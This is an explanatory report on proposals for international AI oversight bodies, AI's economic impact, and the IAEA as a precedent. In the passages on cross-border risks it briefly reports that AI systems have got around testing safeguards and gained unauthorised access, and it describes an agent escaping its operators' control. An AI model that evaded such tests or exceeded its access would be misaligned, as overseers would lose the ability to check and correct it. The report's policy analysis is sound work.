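# International Institutions for AI Safety Research and Oversight

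## What a joint body would be for, and what exists now

Since 2023, governments, scientists and AI companies have proposed international institutions to deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some proposals would only have experts summarise the research for governments. Others would have a shared staff test AI models before companies release them, or run a joint laboratory, or send inspectors into data centres to check that states keep to agreed limits. At the end of 2026, no international body carries out such inspections, and the United States and China, where developers train most of the leading models, have not opened their laboratories to one.

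### Frontier AI and its makers

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract. Developers train the model on enormous quantities of text, code and images rather than programming each ability, and they learn what it can do largely by testing it afterwards. Companies increasingly run models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and operate other software with little supervision.

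Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which developers measure in operations or specialised chips, and few organisations can pay for it. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada work on a smaller scale. This concentration makes an international institution easier to design, because it would have few laboratories to deal with. But most of them are in the United States or China, and either government can keep its own laboratories out of the institution's reach.

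Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly all domains. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* follows that usage. An American official who uses the term may therefore be referring to any AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

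### Why the risks cross borders

*Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Lewis Ho, 2023) summarises a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. It describes two dangers: people may misuse a model's abilities in software, chemistry or synthetic biology, and a model may fail in ways its developers did not anticipate. Much of the debate in 2026 concerns a third danger, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

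People can misuse AI across borders. A person in one country can rent a model that a company trained in another and use it to attack a hospital in a third. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has copied the weights can run the model without permission, and no government can recall it. An attack with a biological weapon can begin in one country and reach others as the disease spreads. Many countries also use the same few models, so one fault can cause accidents in all of them within days. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control on a networked computer could move to computers in other countries.

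*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which a group of leaders signed, cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. The evidence for the gravest outcomes, a pandemic engineered with AI's help or a lasting loss of human control, comes instead from tests, smaller incidents and forecasts, and people disagree widely about how much weight to give it.

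Even governments that dislike regulation accept that these dangers are international. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects for talks with China, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November 2026, another group of governments and several AI companies went further, agreeing in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

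Many problems cross borders without needing a new institution. Software flaws cross borders, for example, but companies mostly fix them with patches. The case for a joint body also depends on the claim that states will do too little on their own.

### Why a state acting alone does too little

Suppose a government requires its developers to test each new model for six months before release. It pays for the testers, and its companies earn less in the meantime. Every country where people would have used the model or suffered from its use benefits from fewer attacks and accidents. A government that answers to its own voters will count most of the cost but only the benefit at home, so it will require less testing than the world as a whole would want. Safety research has the same problem. If one country pays for a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers, and publishes it, everyone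 else can use it for free, so each country has some reason to wait for another to pay.

Competition makes matters worse. If American developers slow down and Chinese developers do not, the United States may lose commercial and military ground while the risk from Chinese models remains. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American models, so both governments might prefer that everyone slow down but still refuse to go first. Ho wrote that states have economic incentives to undercut each other's regulatory commitments, and he suggested that international institutions might support good practice and even monitor compliance. Monitoring matters because a government has little reason to rely on a rival's promise to hold back if it cannot check that the promise is being kept.

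This argument is sound but easy to overstate. The United States and China are large enough to suffer much of the harm that their own models might do, so they have more reason to invest in safety than a small country would. Developers also gain from being trusted. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, points out that the leading laboratories already submit models to voluntary government tests, partly because they can cite the results as a credential. Countries and developers will probably still do too little safety work, but nobody has measured the shortfall well.

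Not everyone who accepts the reasoning wants restraint. A government that thinks the dangers are modest and the lead is valuable will conclude that it should keep the lead. VOA reported that President Trump, speaking at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, called the technology "almost completely good", conceded that "we have to watch it", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A White House official had already said that Washington would press the G20 countries not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). The dispute with the signatories of the Finnish text is mainly about how large the risks are and what would be lost by delaying.

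Countries that make no frontier models have a separate reason to want a joint body, because others now decide for them. In a 2026 example from Accascina, an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the US Department of Commerce allowed its release to roughly a hundred institutions, all American. The White House made both decisions. European officials complained publicly about the dependence but had no forum to contest it.

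### Seven jobs, often under one name

An international body could do at least seven different things about all this, and each job asks something different of states and companies.

- Assess the evidence. Scientists review the research and tell governments what AI can do and how sure anyone can be, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. This takes expert time and little else.
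- Test models. Technical staff probe a model for dangerous abilities, ideally before its release. They need access to it, which companies can at present usually grant or refuse.
- Fund safety research. Beyond money, researchers need compute and the strongest models to study. Ho warned that a joint project might fail to get adequate access from all the relevant developers.
- Develop advanced AI jointly. States would pool money and chips in one project. Advocates often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states have paid for since 1954. The members would have to share a technology that many of them treat as a strategic asset.
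- Set limits. States could agree on red lines, which forbid a use, behaviour or capability outright, or on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a duty begins, such as a test, a notice to other states or a halt.
- Verify the limits. One party needs some means of checking that another is keeping its word. In the nuclear field the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, does this through safeguards: declarations, accounting and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted material to weapons.
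- Handle incidents. When an agent escapes or attackers exploit a model, someone has to warn other countries and help to organise the response. That depends on prompt reports from companies and governments that may prefer to keep quiet.

"An international AI agency" may mean one or several of these jobs. The Finnish call shows how loosely people use the idea. Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched it on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatories. Its third point invites UN member states to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model passes a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and the call does not provide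 for inspectors. It also does not establish an agency, set thresholds or make any test compulsory, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

Other proposals divide the work differently. Ho described four institutions: a commission to build consensus on the evidence, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a public-private partnership to widen access to advanced AI, and a project for safety research. Accascina would start with a small evaluation unit inside the UN. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal, wants to add compulsory risk registries and an emergency mechanism to the Finnish and Norwegian plan, with an independent technical body to support them.

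The proposals differ most in what a government would have to give up. A panel that reviews papers would require almost no concessions, whereas an inspectorate would put foreign officials inside some of the country's most valuable companies. Supporting "an international agency" therefore commits a government to little until the agency's powers are specified. Which jobs are combined in one body also matters. Ho saw a tension between sharing AI's benefits and preventing the spread of dangerous systems, and a body that built its own models would find it hard to judge impartially whether such models were safe.

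### What exists at the end of 2026

Five arrangements make up most of what governments have built so far.

| Since | Arrangement | Can it bind anyone? | Can it inspect anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit series, from Bletchley to New Delhi | No; declarations and company pledges are voluntary | No |
| 2024 | The Network (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | No | No; national institutes test models where companies agree |
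| September 2024, when it opened for signature | Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, the parties that ratify it, once it is in force | No; parties report to one another |
| 2025 | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | No | No |
| September 2026 | US-China dialogue on AI | No | No |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say at what point they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment and adoption, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. New Delhi followed in February 2026, with access and development high on the agenda.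 The summits' names reflect the shift in focus, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi. The series has brought rivals together and obtained written promises from companies, but it has no permanent staff to check whether anyone kept them.

Only the Council of Europe convention is a treaty. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Eunews (2024) listed the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU among the first ten signatories. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but its ratification counts only towards the five because the EU is not a Council member. The Treaty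 Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, lists Albania, Iceland, Canada and Japan among the countries that have signed but not ratified.

Even in force, the convention would do little about frontier development. It addresses whether the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must apply it to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures. The convention excludes national defence and, in most cases, research on systems that are not yet available for use. It would therefore place little constraint on a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory. The parties are to meet and report on what they have done, but there are no inspections.

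Two political initiatives of late 2026 deal more directly with the AI laboratories, though neither has legal force. The Élysée, President Emmanuel Macron's office, released the text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. The companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to some independent testing, to early warnings and to shutting systems down when they go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the first signatories. Macron later put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, in a message to a summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* also reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed there for states to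 begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The complaint is fair, because a company that breaks its commitments under the Call faces embarrassment but no stated penalty.

Accascina argues more broadly that the UN has spent three years on the "demand side" of AI (ethical guidance, development goals and the effects on societies that receive the technology) and has no meaningful presence on the supply side, where companies train, evaluate and release frontier models. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and there is no shared system for reporting incidents across borders. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models under voluntary agreements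 with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 states should go without the same assurance.

The description is largely right, and the scientific panel does not change that, since a panel can assess published evidence without entering a laboratory. Whether the UN should move towards the supply side is more contested. In September 2026 the Security Council heard from the heads of AI companies about existential risk, and the essay in IPS Journal criticized the meeting for spending too much time on the technology and how to fix it, and for neglecting inequality, work and mental health.

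Accascina proposes that the UN build its evaluation unit from assets it already has, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite the laboratories to extend to it the agreements they honour in London and Washington. This would need no treaty, but the unit would depend on the consent of the companies and probably of their governments. China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, though Accascina sees little willingness in Beijing or Washington to open laboratories to outsiders.

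## Comparing AI's impact with that of earlier technologies

How much power a government should give an international body depends partly on how large AI's effects will be and how quickly they will come. Officials, company heads and researchers try to estimate this by comparing AI with earlier technologies such as steam power, electricity, the internet and nuclear weapons. These comparisons are a sensible way to start, but two people who agree that AI is like electricity may be thinking of different properties of electricity.

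### Four quantities

A comparison can concern how much AI eventually changes output, health or daily life, or how quickly it does so. It can also concern the greatest harm that could plausibly follow, or whether people can undo a mistake once they notice it.

The speed of a change and the size of its lasting effects vary independently. The influenza pandemic of 1918 circled the world within months and killed tens of millions of people, yet most economies were growing again within a few years. Electricity took about four decades to raise factory productivity much, but it then changed almost every industry. AI might spread quickly, as influenza did, and also have effects as large as electricity's. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes a related point by treating AI as involving risk, transformation and continuity all at once.

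| Comparison | Total size | Speed | Worst case | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger, faster Industrial Revolution | About ten times larger | About a decade | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Electricity | Large, mostly indirect | Decades | Modest | Mostly reversible |
| "Normal technology" | Large | Decades | Serious, but societies can prepare | Mostly reversible |
| Nuclear war and pandemics | Unspecified | Unspecified | Extinction | None |

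One way to test a comparison between AI and an earlier technology is to ask what caused the earlier result. Electricity spread slowly because factory owners had to rebuild their factories, so it is a good basis for predicting how fast AI will spread only if AI's users face similar work. Another way is to ask what evidence would count against the comparison, because one that fits every possible observation is of little use to people designing an institution.

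### The Industrial Revolution, larger and faster

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said since 2025 that AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In an early version of the claim, reported in Crouse's (2025) *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, he added that it would be "maybe 10 times faster". He later described this speed as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* repeats the figures but qualifies them with "perhaps". He is referring to AGI, which he defines as a system with all the brain's cognitive capabilities and expects within a few years.

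The Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output per head grew by at most about half a percent a year between 1760 and 1830. Output per head in Britain roughly doubled between 1770 and 1870. If we take that doubling as the Industrial Revolution's effect, and AI's gain is ten times as large and ten times as fast, output per head would rise by 1,000% in a decade, which requires growth of about 27% a year. But "ten times" could also mean ten doublings, in which case output per head would have to double every year. Hassabis probably intends neither calculation, but his claim is too vague to use for planning because it allows both.

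An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3% a year, a good rate for a rich country, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years. After ten years, an economy growing at 3% is about a third larger, while one growing at 30% is nearly fourteen times its original size.

Sceptics answer that industrialisation took a century because people had to build railways, train workers and reorganise firms, and that more capable machines do not remove those delays. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) replies that steam and electricity took decades to spread, whereas developers can distribute AI almost instantly over existing networks. This is true of access to a chatbot, but much less clearly true of AI's use in hospitals, power grids and construction, which would also have to contribute to growth of 27% a year.

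### What separates a low estimate from a high one

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, gives one of the best-known low estimates, a gain of at most about 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each. He took about 20% of tasks to be open to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving at a little over 14%.

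In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI could raise the world's growth rate about tenfold, to something like 30% a year. They found this plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted. At present, an economy that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets less than twice the output. If AI could do the workers' jobs, the economy could use its output to make more AI workers as well as more machines, so each increase in output would make a larger one possible.

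Much of the gap between the estimates comes from the share of work that AI takes over. Acemoglu models AI that makes a small set of existing tasks cheaper, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that does nearly everything. He also excludes the possibility that AI speeds up science and looks only ten years ahead, while they ask what would happen once such systems exist. Both could therefore be right about the cases they describe. But Acemoglu's inputs look too low for 2026. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision, and models have improved a lot since.

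The high estimate becomes more likely if AI speeds up AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose 1% better AI produces 0.5% more research progress, and 1% more research progress produces 1.2% better AI. The product of these elasticities is 0.6, so each trip round the loop adds less than the one before and the effect dies away. If the product were above 1, the effect would build on itself. Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

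Even a strong feedback loop need not produce an instant explosion, because each round of improvement takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If every round takes six months, only four fit into two years, and capability stays finite however large the improvements become. If each round takes half as long as the last (six months, then three, then six weeks), infinitely many fit into a single year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. This seems hard to achieve, since training runs and chip factories take time. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential yet always finite, and treaty negotiations could not keep up with that either.

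### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Hassabis also compares AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire. The comparison fits his claim about the size of AGI's impact, but electricity is a less suitable precedent for its speed.

Economists classify electricity, steam and the computer as general-purpose technologies. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three defining traits of such technologies: many industries can use them, they keep improving, and they complement other innovations. The paper argues that AI has all three traits and that its largest effects may come from the inventions it makes possible.

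Those effects can take a long time. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many early adopters replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The bigger gains came after firms gave each machine its own motor and redesigned their buildings around the flow of work.

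If AI follows this path, people will use it widely for years before it raises national productivity much. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because measured productivity can dip while firms pay for the reorganisation, then rise later. People have taken up AI faster than they did electricity. A 2024 study by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, cited in *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), found that about 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI two years after its first mass-market product. The internet had reached about 20% at the same stage.

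The current figures do not clearly favor either side of the dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which reviews the dispute, notes that rapid uptake suggests lower barriers than history would imply. However, the absence of an economy-wide effect is consistent with both slow integration and the early part of a J-curve. The review also cites METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, which found that people's impressions of how much AI helped them did not match the measured effect. Surveys in which workers call AI useful are therefore weak evidence about output.

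People who expect AI to spread quickly argue that, unlike electricity, systems more capable than today's might remove the obstacles to their own adoption. The slow spread of earlier technologies would then be no guide to AI's. This is a serious argument, but some of the obstacles are laws, budgets and habits. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is widely recognized, and a lack of more capable computers is not what is holding it back.

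### "AI as normal technology"

The air traffic example comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists whose *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) builds a general account of AI on this kind of reasoning. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, so "normal" does not mean minor. But they think those effects will arrive slowly even if capabilities continue to advance fast.

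"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from invention to impact into stages. Narayanan's slides of the same title use software as an example. A language model is a new capability, a code editor built on it is a product, individuals who write simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and highly personalised software would be the later adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model mainly helps with the first.

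*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are old, and usage may have changed a good deal since.

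More recent economic evidence mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) accepts their view of the labour market. By their account, Thompson relies on average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Averages can hide losses in particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job, and tend to reflect changes late. The same figures do not support Hassabis's timetable, but they cannot refute it, because he expects most of the change after AGI arrives.

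AI capabilities have advanced faster. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Under their theory, capabilities can advance this rapidly for years while employment figures remain unremarkable.

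This also makes the theory hard to test. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Kapoor and Narayanan jump from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. Early effects would be gradual in either case. The *Guide* replies that Kapoor and Narayanan are only describing how any capability comes to affect society, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal, and it concedes that many readers find this almost tautological. They predict that 2027 will look much like 2025 but decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045, years that someone designing an institution to last for decades needs to know about.

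The *Guide* acknowledges that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, which it considered nowhere close in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loops are strengthening makes that judgment less convincing but falls well short of refuting it.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge another gap in the argument from slow adoption, which is that an attacker can do harm without retraining a workforce or winning over a regulator. On misuse, they argue instead that defenders can keep up if societies prepare. Thompson disagrees. He thinks AI's dangers are unusual because new ones emerge that even the developers did not foresee. Someone can therefore accept the comparison with electricity for AI's effect on jobs but not for its dangers.

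### Nuclear war and pandemics

The best-known comparison of AI's dangers with other risks is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, as an opinion article in Time noted that year.

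The sentence ranks AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but gives no probability, date or mechanism, and does not claim that AI works like a bomb or a virus. It concerns the worst case, extinction, which is irreversible. There are historical figures for the two older dangers, though none for extinction. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, and nuclear weapons have killed people in only one war. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, and nine states have them eight decades after the first test. Decades without a nuclear war do not show that the danger is small, and by the same reasoning a few years without an AI catastrophe would prove little.

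Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but no such line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A system that helps a chemist find a drug might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI also differs from nuclear technology in that private firms in many countries develop it, anyone can copy a published model, and it has not yet caused mass deaths.

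But most of these differences concern how hard AI is to control. They are no reason to think the worst case is milder, and a danger that spreads more easily is, if anything, worse. Much of the criticism also doesn't apply to the comparison with pandemics, since a virus, like AI, copies itself, crosses borders unnoticed and needs no state's support.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, so AI removes only some of the obstacles, and governments can strengthen the rest. This lowers the probability of a catastrophe without ruling one out. The 2026 evidence is also partial. The incidents behind the Finnish call suggest that operators can temporarily lose control of a system, but extinction would require much more than that, and nobody has a reliable method for estimating how likely the remaining steps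 are.

### How much time there is, and whether mistakes can be corrected

Twelve years passed between the first atomic test in July 1945 and the founding of the IAEA. In that time, an economy growing at 3% a year becomes about 43% larger, while one growing at 30% becomes about 23 times as large. If Hassabis is right about the speed of change, an AI agency that took as long to set up would open after most of the change had happened.

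At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause to let regulation and society catch up, if every other company joined. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and added that a pause needs international agreement, which takes time. His own plan starts with a voluntary American testing body, which a government could set up sooner than it could negotiate a treaty.

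Speed also affects how well people can correct mistakes. Britain dealt with some harms of industrialisation, such as child labour in factories, through a series of laws passed over several decades. If legislators had to pass the same series in ten years, they would have much less time to see whether one law had worked before writing the next.

If AI's impact resembles electricity's, governments would have time to begin with a small body that gathers evidence and enlarge it as problems appear. Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures such as finding flaws in hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think attempts to contain dangerous capabilities would delay their spread by a few months at most. But they accept that good testing before release could give defenders time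 to prepare, so their view allows for joint testing, though it offers much less support for inspectors in data centres.

The 2023 statement, by contrast, treats extinction as a possible outcome. If that is the worst case, an institution has to exist before the first catastrophe and act on forecasts, whereas nuclear governance, as Klyman and Piliero observe, was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Some restrictions based on forecasts will turn out to have been unnecessary. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of encryption software, which the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s before courts and officials reversed the policy. They fear that controls on AI would be harder to remove and would grow with each new technology. That is a real drawback, but a government can at least repeal a bad rule, while it cannot recall a model's weights after publication.

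Shared testing and incident reporting would be useful whichever comparison with earlier technologies proves right, and governments could start both now. Binding limits make most sense if AI advances quickly or its worst errors are permanent, so states could agree in advance on the evidence that would bring such limits into force. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish data on how much their models speed up the companies' own research, and measurements based on that data could serve as such evidence.

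## Choosing an existing institution as a model

Many proposals for an international AI body take an older institution as their model. In spring 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an IAEA for superintelligence, and Guterres soon supported the idea. Interest in a single institution had faded within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), but the idea survives in Støre's comparison of his proposed body with the IAEA. Designers can learn from an older institution's history which powers states will accept and where the rules fail, but the institution is a poor guide if it succeeded for reasons that do not apply to AI.

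### Testing a precedent

The political scientist Julia Morse, writing in Microsoft's *Global Governance*, advises governments to identify their most urgent cooperation problem before they choose a type of institution. If they do not yet agree that AI poses significant risks, a panel like the IPCC may be suitable. If the risks are clear and good practice can avoid them, a body like the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks, might be enough. If they expect some countries to ignore the standards, they need a body whose findings lead other states or businesses to impose penalties.

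A designer can turn this advice into four steps:

1. Name the job that the new body must do.
2. List the conditions that allowed the older institution to do that job.
3. Check whether AI meets each condition.
4. State what must change where it does not, and drop the precedent if too little of it would be left.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) can assess the evidence on climate change because climate scientists publish most of it. AI companies keep much of the evidence about their models private, so an AI panel modeled on the IPCC would also need some way to see company data.

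### Two lists of possible models

The four institutions Ho summarised come from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from eight functions, such as setting standards and controlling inputs like chips, and groups those that fit together. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, uses seven models instead. The review covers 35 commonly cited examples of these models, 24 promising examples neglected in the literature, and 49 proposals for new AI bodies.

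| Model in the review | Precedents people often cite | Nearest institution in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus and norms | OECD, G7, G20 | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Civil aviation and money-laundering bodies, World Trade Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA, arms control treaties | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
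| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board, Interpol's alerts | None |
| Joint research | CERN, International Space Station | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

Maas and Villalobos classify the IAEA as both a regulator and an enforcer, and put its fuel bank under distribution. They also suggest its 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a neglected model for emergencies. Their review found that most proposals were vague about the features an institution would need.

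Instead of founding a new body, governments can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, or adapt existing institutions. They have grown less keen on treaties since the IAEA was founded. Morse counts nearly 150 informal international bodies, more than double the number at the end of the Cold War, while growth in treaty-based ones has stalled. Anyone copying an institution from the 1940s or 1950s has to ask whether states would still join it.

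### How the IAEA came about

The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology failed. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to a new UN commission. According to the IAEA's *Years in Review*, the plan would have created an international Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work. The authority would also have inspected peaceful research and punished violators. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the plan did not say when the United States would destroy its own bombs, and the Soviet Union, which had none, saw it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on making and using the weapons instead. The commission failed to reach agreement over the next three years, and the first Soviet test in 1949 effectively ended its role.

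In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered a more modest bargain, in which countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology and accept checks that they were not using it for weapons. The IAEA began on 29 July 1957, after 26 countries had ratified its statute, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). The statute requires the agency to promote nuclear energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes.

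Inspection became a general duty only later. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non Proliferation* recounts that US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. The two superpowers formed a tacit partnership to limit the spread. Formal negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which came into force in 1970. The treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards but exempted the five recognised nuclear powers.

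RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support this, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing, and five states had tested weapons by then.

The inspections proved too weak. According to FDD (2021), a Washington think tank, Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Taiwan all started or advanced secret weapons programmes in the 1980s and 1990s despite safeguards. Inspectors had mainly checked whether a government's declarations were correct. The agency's board decided that they also had to check whether the declarations were complete, by looking for undeclared activities. Existing agreements allowed some of the stronger measures, but others needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the board therefore approved a model Additional Protocol,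 which each state may sign or decline.

The International Atomic Energy Agency took 40 years to acquire its present powers, and some critics cited by Maas and Villalobos doubt that AI leaves time for such gradual growth. Morse traces those powers to a shared US and Soviet interest, and to a bargain in which other states accepted inspection in exchange for technology they could not get elsewhere. Inspectors also had physical materials to track, because building a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

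### Uranium, chips and model weights

An AI agency would need an equivalent material to count. The two candidates are AI chips and model weights.

| | Bomb-grade uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few states can make it | Few companies can make them, for now | None once someone publishes them |
| Copying | Impossible | Requires a chip factory | Cheap and almost instant |
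| Detectability | Inspectors can measure and sample it | Large data centres are visible, small stocks are not | Very low |
| Civilian value | Narrow | Wide | Wide |
| Ownership | Governments and tightly licensed companies | Mostly private companies | Private companies, or anyone after publication |

Chips are the closer match. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production and depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. A few governments could therefore restrict sales, or at least record who buys. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this control is unlikely to last. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and says that Chinese companies could in time make comparable ones.

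A limit on chips would also weaken as training became more efficient. Physics largely fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Inspectors who watched only the largest data centres would then miss such a run. The estimates date from 2022 and rest partly on image recognition, so the rate for today's models may differ.

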